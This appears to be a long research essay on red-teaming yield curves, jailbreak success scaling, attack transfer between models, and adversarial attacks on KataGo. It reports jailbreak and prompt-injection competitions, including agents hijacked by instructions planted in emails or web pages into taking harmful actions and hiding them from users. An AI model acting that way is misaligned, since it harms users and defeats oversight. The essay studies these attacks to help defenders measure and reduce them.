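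The increase in reports went well beyond one company's project. Hendrix and Faler (2026) noted in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Software evidently contained far more undiscovered flaws than earlier discovery rates had suggested. But Anderson's formula predicts a new batch of flaws whenever search improves greatly, so the increase doesn't show how many remain. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and it has argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero days.

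The data-transfer program curl is a useful test case because it has billions of installations and people have audited its code unusually thoroughly. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* how another Anthropic scanning service sent curl's maintainers a list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November. The service rated 44 as low severity and one as medium. In an October talk, Stenberg had already said that new findings tended to be less serious (Stenberg 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). He expected the number of reports to keep growing for now and probably to slow eventually.

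A drop in severity helps users, but it doesn't necessarily mean that flaws are running out. Testers find the easiest flaws first, and these aren't always the most serious. In Rescorla's data, people found severe flaws slightly more slowly than others. In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) suggested a better measure, the age of reported flaws. If tools were catching nearly everything, almost all new reports would be about recently written code.

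Stenberg also receives duplicate reports from people who run the same tools, and he thinks others would probably have found the 45 flaws if Anthropic hadn't. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected this kind of overlap to help defenders, but it helps only if defenders fix the flaws, because attackers with similar tools can find them too.

### Does repair keep pace?

By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities, and they had patched 75. Anthropic said the number was low because it was early in the usual 90-day period before publication, some patches probably went uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code moved faster, patching more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with another Anthropic model. However, Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding*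 points out that Anthropic didn't say how many vulnerabilities those companies had found, so the share they fixed is unclear.

In curl's case, most of the work is in checking the reports. Stenberg says each one takes hours or days to assess, but a confirmed flaw is usually quick to fix. His talk quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would have cost $128,000 in labour. AI models often present the opposite problem, since a developer may easily confirm a failure but have no complete fix for it.

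Anderson joked in 2001 that his defender would send so many bug reports that Microsoft would start to ignore them. In October 2026, curl's maintainers made all reports of low and medium severity public so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026) called the change part of a "survival strategy" in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Attackers can now also see those flaws before the team has fixed them.

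AI can write patches, but so far less reliably than it finds flaws. In tests of ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reported by CyberScoop, the models' patches were more likely to fail than to fully fix a vulnerability, and some introduced new flaws. Gaynor advises overwhelmed teams to accept slightly slower fixes for individual flaws while they work on changes that prevent whole classes of flaws. By Gaynor's count, such changes could address six of the ten most common causes of the vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in 2025.

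## How quickly does red-teaming stop finding new failures?

Most published red-teaming campaigns don't show whether testers were running out of new failures to find. They report the number of successful attacks, which can keep rising long after testers stop finding new failures. In the campaigns with the most detailed data, a few weaknesses account for many successful attacks, and most of the rest have no known pattern.

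### Successes and distinct failures

A yield curve plots the number of new, distinct failures found against the effort spent looking, which can be measured in attempts, hours or money. The number of successful attacks can be much higher, because a tester can use the same weakness hundreds of times. For ordinary software, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) cites tests in which 4,000 crashes came from 363 distinct bugs, or about 11 crashes per bug.

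The shape of the curve depends on how common each kind of failure is. Suppose a random attempt reveals failure i with probability pᵢ. The expected number of distinct failures after n attempts is then

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

The table applies this formula to two invented systems that both fail on 10% of random attempts. The first has five kinds of failure, each occurring in 2% of attempts. The second has 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100,000 attempts.

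| Attempts | Successful attacks on either system | Distinct failures found, five common kinds | Distinct failures found, 10,000 rare kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 952 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 6,321 |

After 1,000 attempts, both testers can report 100 successful attacks, but the first has found every kind of failure and the second has found only 1% of them. If a system had a few common failures and many rare ones, the number of different failures found would rise steeply at first and then keep rising slowly.

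### Estimating what testers have missed

Testers can estimate how close they are to the flat part of the curve from their own records. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who faced a similar problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) recounts. If f₁ is the number of kinds of failure that testers have seen exactly once in n attempts, then

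chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind ≈ f₁/n.

If testers have made 1,000 attempts and seen 12 kinds of failure once each, the estimated chance that the next attempt finds a new kind is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. At that rate, they can expect a new kind about every 83 attempts. The failures they have seen many times don't affect the estimate.

This works because an attempt would have been a new discovery for someone who had seen the other 999 only if its kind of failure appears nowhere else in the record. That is true of 12 of the 1,000 attempts. In the table's first system, a tester would almost certainly have seen every kind more than once after 1,000 attempts, so the estimate would be close to zero. In the second, about 99 kinds would have appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of 9.9%. The estimate therefore distinguishes the two systems, which counting successes alone would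 not do.

Ecologists use this and other methods to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied them to fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In one example, Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image-processing library and counted the different paths the inputs took through its code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once, which implied a new path about every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the expected wait had grown to about 15 minutes.

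The library didn't crash once in a week of testing, but the estimate was still useful. An input that causes a crash on an unexplored path also finds a new path, so the chance that the next input finds any new path is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals such a crash.

The basic estimate assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from the same set of possibilities, but fuzzers build on inputs that worked before. Ten minutes into the test of the image library, a related method predicted that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the code by 15 minutes. It reached 83.3%. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes later work by Böhme and colleagues, who found that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk from undiscovered bugs when the search adapts in this way. Human red-teamers are even further from random sampling, because they copy each other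 and return to whatever worked last time.

The result also depends on how the analyst groups failures into kinds. If every differently worded attack counts as a separate kind, nearly all of them will appear only once and the search will look endless. The search will look finished after the first success if the analyst puts everything under "gave a harmful answer". There is no agreed way to choose between these extremes for AI models.

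### The rising price of the next bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how fast the computing needed for each new discovery grows in ordinary software. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of computing time in total. They then used the recorded runs to calculate what would have happened with more machines, assuming the machines could share discoveries without overhead.

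With 512 machines, the fuzzer would need less than a minute to find the same bugs that one machine had found in about six hours. But each additional bug found in the same amount of time required multiplying the number of machines. If doubling the machines reveals one more bug, for example, finding ten more takes about 1,000 times as many.

Anderson's formula for tested software also implies this pattern, which favours a defender who searches first and fixes what they find. Böhme and Falk imagine a company that finds five critical bugs with 2.5 million machines and fixes them. An attacker using the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for the same time would find at most five more. But an attacker who targets users without the patches only has to find the old bugs again, which takes little effort.

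*UltraFuzz* (2020) questions the law because the speed of its well-coordinated fuzzers grew more than proportionally with the number of machines. More importantly, the law describes only one method of searching. A new method, such as the AI tools of 2026, can reach bugs that the old one almost never would, and discoveries then follow a new curve.

### The campaigns of 2022

In an early red-teaming campaign, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues paid people to attack Anthropic's models and published 38,961 of the attacks. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. The main results compare how well attacks worked on different models and don't track how many new failures each day of testing added, but other researchers can sort the published attacks into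 kinds.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) measured how long people took to find failures in a classifier. The researchers built the classifier to stop a story-writing model from describing injuries, and contractors rewrote passages until it let an injury through. Before adversarial training, the contractors' total time divided by their number of successes was 13 minutes with a tool to help them and 20 minutes without it. Afterwards, it was 26 minutes with the tool and 44 minutes without it.

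The remaining failures also seemed somewhat milder. A researcher rated ten passages per classifier for severity without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and those that fooled the later classifiers tended to score lower. However, time per success doesn't show whether training removed some kinds of failure entirely or made all of them harder to find. The yield curve would flatten sooner if some kinds were gone, whereas if all were just harder to find, it would take longer to reach the same total.

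### Two public competitions

Campaigns have since become far larger. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition sponsored by the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios. In one, an agent working as a medical clerk was supposed to keep other patients' records private.

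More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4% of the total. The paper's own average of 12.7% is higher because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. Participants could keep adding successes even after they had broken all 22 models in every scenario. The organizers awarded part of the $171,800 in prizes for the number of successes, which gave participants a reason to repeat attacks that worked.

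The researchers found that most successful attacks suited one scenario and one model, but a significant minority worked much more widely with small changes. One template succeeded in 58% of scenarios against one model and in 33% against two others. Reusing known failures took little effort, as it does with software bugs. The organizers also tried 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models. One try per scenario broke each model in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten tries broke most models in nearly all of them.

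*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a second competition and gives more detail about how failures were distributed. Participants planted instructions in material an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

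For every model, total successes rose in nearly a straight line as attempts accumulated. This doesn't show whether new failures were running out, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates and counted an attack with one word changed as another success. In the table of invented systems, successes also rise in a straight line for the system with only five kinds of failure. Some of the competition's lines became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective attack and started reusing it.

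The number of scenarios in which each model failed is a rough measure of distinct failures. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds but Opus 4.5 in only 13. The researchers also searched for groups of almost identically worded attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one person, and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Fixing the weakness behind those attacks could therefore prevent failures in about half the scenarios.

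But the researchers found only five such groups, which contained 117 attacks, less than 5% of those they compared. The other attacks may not have been scattered, because some could have formed large groups within one or two scenarios, and attacks with different wording can exploit the same weakness.

Dziemian and colleagues also sorted all the attempts into 27 general strategies. The most effective one succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 3.2% overall, so knowing an attack's strategy would hardly have helped a defender predict whether it would work. The choice of model mattered much more. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, which suggests that its remaining weaknesses were widely shared. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

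Chance also inflated the number of successes. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed, although at least half worked again against the Claude and GPT models.

This campaign comes closer than the others described here to separating concentrated failures from scattered ones. However, the Good-Turing estimate requires the number of kinds of attack that appeared exactly once, and that figure is missing. The organizers shared the full data with the British and American government institutes for AI security but published only 95 of the successful attacks, so outsiders can't calculate it.

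### Microsoft's hundred products

Companies also test their products privately. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's red team, which had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The paper offers eight lessons and five case studies, but doesn't report how many distinct failures the team found or how long it took to find them, so we can't tell from it how the rate of new failures changed over time or whether the failures were concentrated.

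Harmful outputs are harder to count than ordinary security flaws. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, testers may not know how often it would do so again, why it worked or which other prompts would have the same effect. They may not even agree that the answer is harmful. Ordinary security flaws are usually reproducible and easy to explain. In one case study, an outdated component in a video-processing product let attackers reach the company's internal systems. The developers updated the component and cut off its access to the network. The testers could count this as one flaw and one repair, but they had no equally clear unit for a chatbot that sometimes responds badly to a person in distress.

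Repeated testing can at least show how often a failure occurs. To look for gender bias in an image generator, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. They don't expect red-teaming to end, and they recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make an attack cost more than it is worth.

### Early successes against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

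Automated attacks let researchers test many more requests under the same conditions. In June 2026, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the results. Another AI model wrote the attacks, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

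In the most effective of four families of attack, the attacking model could revise its approach over up to three steps. These attacks succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. About 52% of the successes against Fable 5 (247 of 477) and 54% of those against Fable 5.1 (364 of 670) came at the first step. These shares are approximate because the totals don't match the 393 and 685 successes that the judges confirmed.

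Franco concludes that attackers gain less and less from further steps. This differs from a flattening yield curve, because the steps represent effort on one request, while the curve counts new kinds of failure across a whole campaign. An attacker could succeed at the first step on thousands of requests and exploit a different weakness each time. The tests also stopped after three steps, so they can't show what a more patient attacker would achieve.

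Failures in the study were concentrated in certain subjects. The study divided the requests into 55 subcategories, and the table compares each model's overall result with its result in one of its weakest subcategories. The figures are the share of attempts that succeeded, counting only the two families of attack used on all three models.

| Model | All subcategories | One of the weakest subcategories |
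|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.8% | 26.7%, phishing and ransomware |
| Fable 5 | 2.7% | 21.7%, misinformation |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.2% | 45.6%, psychological manipulation |

Such a table can help a developer decide where to concentrate safety training, or an attacker decide what to ask for. The weak subjects differed between models. Attacks on requests about software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. But failures within a subject may have many causes. The published results show that failures were concentrated in certain subjects, but not how many distinct weaknesses the attacker had found.

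Another of the four attack families disguised requests in fixed ways and did not adapt to refusals. These attacks succeeded in only 97 of about 94,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco infers that safety training has largely fixed these well-known weaknesses. If so, developers have had considerable success against a group of failures that follow an easily described pattern.

### When the tester is the limit

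A yield curve can also flatten because the testers have found everything they can. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by having language models attack each other in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the attacking models' safety training so that these models would cooperate. They measured success as the share of 50 harmful requests that the attacker got the target to fulfil, usually within 25 tries, and capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

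More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If a and t are the attacker's and target's test scores, the typical relationship was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79,

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). By this formula, an attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests against an equally capable target. An attacker that scores 80% on the test succeeds on about 71% of requests against a target that scores 60%. If they swap roles, the success rate is about 8%.

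A red team that keeps the same testers while the models it tests improve could therefore find fewer and fewer failures even if the models had as many weaknesses as before. The Good-Turing estimate can't correct for this, since it predicts only what the same testers would find if they continued in the same way. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them, and that stronger openly available models will put existing systems at greater risk. They also cite earlier findings that success grows as a power law with the number of attempts, so a weak attacker can partly compensate by making more attempts.

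Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, which may explain part of Fable 5.1's worse result. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would show whether it does, but Franco hasn't done so.

A model's resistance to attack depends on more than its capability. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than their test scores predicted, probably because of intensive safety training. In the 2026 competition, where the attackers were people, the link between a model's capability and its resistance was weak and not statistically significant. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their four automated methods don't cover everything human testers do. People learn from each success and apply it to the next target, like the participant whose 63 similar attacks worked in 21 scenarios.

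## Does an attacker need a pattern?

An attacker who can try often enough doesn't need a pattern. If an AI system fails at random on one in 1,000 tries, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure. After 3,000 tries, the chance is 95%. A pattern matters most when tries are few, expensive or risky.

### Trying again

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

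1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

When the failure rate p is small, a patch that halves it only doubles the number of tries an attacker needs. This assumes the tries are independent. If a system always gives the same safe answer to the same input, repeating that input achieves nothing, so the attacker has to change something between tries.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested whether repeated attempts could get harmful information from the leading models of the time. Each model received 159 harmful requests in up to 10,000 slightly different versions, and a request counted as successful if any answer contained harmful information. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.6% of the requests succeeded when made once in plain wording, 41% succeeded within 100 varied tries, and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, 89% succeeded within 10,000. In a comparison on three models, 500 tries with varied versions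 succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as 500 tries with the plain wording.

For many models, the results roughly followed a power law,

−log(S) = aN^(−b),

where S is the attack success rate, here the share of requests broken within N tries, and a and b are constants for each model. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 and 10,000 tries imply that a is about 3.2 (with natural logarithms) and b about 0.28. With these values, the formula predicts 75% at 6,000 tries, and the measured figure was 74%. Hughes and colleagues also used the first 1,000 tries to forecast the success rate at 10,000, and for text requests they were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

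### Why the average rises slowly

The power law is puzzling, because the formula for repeated tries implies much faster progress. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference. Suppose request i has a success chance of pᵢ per try. Its chance of breaking within k tries is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Since −log(1 − x) is close to x when x is small, for large k

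−log(chance for request i) ≈ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

This falls exponentially, and the data from Hughes and colleagues showed the same exponential fall for individual requests.

The published success rate, however, is an average over requests that differ greatly in difficulty. If f(p) describes how common each success chance is, the share of requests still unbroken after k tries is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp.

By then, the attacker has probably broken every request whose success chance is well above 1/k, so most of those left have a lower chance. If f(p) is close to Cp^(b−1) near zero, the remaining share shrinks roughly as k^(−b), which is a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if f(p) has this form near zero, where the very hard requests are.

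For example, suppose the requests' chances of success per try are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after k tries is 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after 10 tries and 1% after 100. A single request with a 50% chance per try would have a 0.1% chance of remaining unbroken after 10 tries. One model, Llama 3 8B, complied with every request within the allowed number of tries. It had no group of very hard requests, and the attack success rate rose faster than any power law.

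An average success rate can therefore mislead about any particular request. The fixed disguises in Franco's tests, for example, worked in roughly 0.1% of attempts, but a few weak requests may account for most of those successes, while others might fail even after millions of tries. So 1,000 tries wouldn't necessarily give any particular request a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. In tests of five open models, the exponent b rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at a few hundred. Biroli attributes the rise to very hard requests being rarer than a power law requires. If so, a forecast from the first 100 tries underestimates what an attacker can achieve with 10,000. Hughes and colleagues' earlier forecasts were also too low for the models that gave way most often.

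Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential progress. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests in a test, because the hardest request determines the end of the curve once the attacker has succeeded on all the others. The models in the study were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the automatic judge was unreliable. People who checked a sample of the answers it had flagged for one model found only 14% of them harmful. But the exponent also drifted under a stricter judge. Both accounts predict that an attacker who keeps trying will make progress, but they differ on how quickly.

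### Forecasting failures that testing missed

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries, see no failures and then release it to users who send billions. The Good-Turing estimate helps little here, because it relies on failures that testers have already seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's small chance of producing a bad answer, even for queries that have never produced one, and then measures how the highest of these chances grows with the number of queries.

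Their method assumes that −log(−log Q(n)) rises in a straight line with log n, where Q(n) is set so that only one query in n has a chance of a bad answer higher than Q(n). Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The line predicts a chance of about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

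Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. In the misuse tests, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse tests, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

The total risk can be high even when no single query is risky. If query i has a chance pᵢ of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is

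1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. A developer can therefore learn that a diffuse failure is likely without knowing what will trigger it. However, the forecasts depend on later queries resembling the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to a model's answers, and they forecast at most a thousandfold increase in queries.

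### What a pattern adds

Someone who knows a reliable trigger can succeed on the first try, choose when to attack, and reuse the trigger on every copy of the system. Prompts found by retrying are less reliable. When Hughes and colleagues repeated prompts that had already succeeded, the prompts worked only about 20% of the time. Even so, a prompt with a 20% success rate has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

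Image classifiers provided an early example of a trigger that works on most inputs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single patterns of tiny pixel changes that could be added to many different photos to change a classifier's answer. Depending on the network, one such pattern changed the answer on 78% to 94% of photos that the researchers hadn't used to make it. A pattern made for one network, VGG-19, also changed the answers of five others on 54% to 74% of photos.

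Retraining one network on altered photos helped only a little. A new pattern still changed its answer on 76% of photos, down from 94% before retraining. Testing on ordinary photos would never have revealed this weakness, because the failing inputs share a feature that an attacker has to add.

### Scattered errors can have close neighbours

Diffuse errors may also be easier to trigger than they look. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) showed that seemingly random errors, such as a classifier mislabeling 1 in 100 copies of a photo with random noise added, imply that adversarial examples exist much closer to the original photo than the noisy copies are.

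Their argument treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The small colour images in one of their tests have 3,072 such values. Random noise with standard deviation σ in each value moves the point a distance of about σ√3,072, so the noisy copies lie close to the surface of a sphere around the original. Suppose that a flat boundary separates the classifier's correct answers from its errors. If a share μ of noisy copies fall on the wrong side, the distance from the original to the nearest error is

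d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the noisy copies are about 5.54 away from the original, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away. In so many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a flat cut that removes even 1% of the surface has to pass close to the centre.

Real classifiers don't have flat boundaries, but for most images the nearest errors that Ford and colleagues found were about as far away as the formula predicts. Lowering the error rate helps little, because under the formula a drop from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error, from 0.23 to 0.48.

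This weakens the contrast between diffuse and systematic failures. An ordinary user sees rare errors with nothing in common, but an attacker who can work out which way to change an input can cause one deliberately, without needing a description of the errors that a person would understand. The result applies to images and random noise, though, and there is no equally simple way to measure the distance between requests in words.

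### Why attacks transfer

Models often share weak points, so an attacker doesn't always have to start again with each one. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) explained why in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that classifiers rely on patterns that help predict the right label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same fragile patterns, so the same change can fool both.

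To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made changes to training images that people could hardly see but that caused a standard classifier to misclassify each image. They labelled every image with the classifier's wrong answer. To a person, the whole set looked mislabelled, but a new classifier trained on it still did well on ordinary photos. The tiny changes must therefore have contained information useful for recognizing real objects. The researchers acknowledged that adversarial examples can have other causes too.

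A more recent explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, a reading of feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum covers all the other features. Ordinary inputs activate only a few features, which keeps the sum small. An attack can activate many overlapping features slightly, until together they change the result. People see meaningless noise in the altered image because the features involved have nothing to do with each other.

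Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only with an indirect measure of superposition. They suggest that adversarial training has a drawback because a network with less superposition can represent less.

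In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) measured how often attacks on one artificial network transferred to another. The share that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' arrangements of features became more alike. They concluded that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

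### Errors that language models share

Language models also have many errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared models on two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors were unrelated. If c is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, their measure has the form

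(c − e)/(1 − e).

It is zero for unrelated models and 1 for identical ones. By this measure, mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

Later studies tested larger groups of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems.

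| Study | What it counted | Observed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 71 models | Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 60% | 33% by chance |
| The same study, 349 models | Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 42% | 13% by chance |
| Kohli, 9 models | Questions that all models got wrong | 5.1% | Less than 0.1% if errors were independent |
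| Chen, 67 models | Problems that all models got wrong | 5.2% | 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs |

Chen's result rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that comparing models in pairs understates how often a whole group fails together. Kohli calculated that the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models, k models are worth

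k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

votes. With Kohli's φ of 0.39, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes. Forecasts show a similar overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

In the 2026 competition, attacks that had worked on the most robust model often worked on the others too. Shared wrong answers are less direct evidence that attacks will transfer, because a model that misses a mathematics problem may still refuse a harmful request. Transfer also varies between kinds of system. Several Go programs share the weakness with rings of stones, but a road sign that fools a laboratory model may not fool a commercial car.

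### The cost of a failed try

How useful a pattern is to an attacker depends on what happens when an attack fails. In a chat service, very little usually happens. When Hughes and colleagues allowed up to 100 tries per request against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on half of the requests and the run cost about $9. A bank that sees someone repeatedly fail an identity check may freeze the account or call the police. Someone who wants to make one particular car misread a sign as it passes may get only one try.

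Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, and that each failure ends the attack with probability q, because the attacker gets caught, locked out or runs out of time. The chance of eventual success is

p/(p + (1 − p)q).

The table shows this formula's results for an attacker without a pattern, who succeeds in 0.1% of tries, and for one with a good pattern, who succeeds in 90%. The values of q are invented.

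| Setting | Chance that a failure ends the attack | Eventual success without a pattern | Eventual success with a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Bank's identity check | 1 in 20 | 2% | 99% |
| One car passing once | Certain | 0.1% | 90% |

In the chat service, both attackers almost always succeed, so removing a pattern gives little protection if many scattered failures remain. At the bank, an attacker's success depends almost entirely on the pattern. With the car, the result depends on the attacker's goal. An altered sign left by the road gives the attacker a new try with every passing car, so an attacker who doesn't care which car misreads it is in much the same position as one attacking the chat service.

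A defender can therefore reduce the danger from diffuse failures without finding any of them, by limiting the number of tries, watching for repeated failed attempts and closing the accounts behind them. These measures do little against an attacker whose first try will probably work, or one who can practise elsewhere. Someone who owns the same model of car, or has an openly available AI model with similar weaknesses, can fail thousands of times in private until an attack works, then use that attack on the real target.

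## Why did patching not cure Go programs of a known weakness?

Each patch to the Go program KataGo stopped nearly all the attacks its developer had trained it on, but new attacks on the same weakness kept working. KataGo misjudges its own stones when they form a large ring. This looks like one flaw to a person, but it seems to be a great many separate flaws in the program's neural network, and each patch fixed only some of them.

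### The game and the program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

KataGo, created by the programmer David Wu, was the strongest openly available Go program when researchers began attacking it. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches through possible continuations. The number of "visits" is roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With no search, the 2022 version played like one of Europe's top 100 players, and with 4,096 visits it played far better than any human. More visits also make KataGo harder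 to trick, so an attacker's win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many visits KataGo used.

### A rule that worked

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attacking programs against a fixed copy of KataGo. These programs had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to its weights.

The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early. The attacker claimed one corner and left a few stones scattered in KataGo's much larger area. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, those stones stopped the area from counting, so KataGo lost if the game ended before it had captured them. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, although its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. With a method of predicting KataGo's moves that took more computing, it also won 88% of games when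 KataGo searched with 8 visits per move, which was about the most search it could beat.

The researchers stopped this attack with a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it still has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. With 2,048 visits each, the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one. Premature passing is easy to define exactly, so one rule could cover every case without the network having to recognize any of them.

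### The ring

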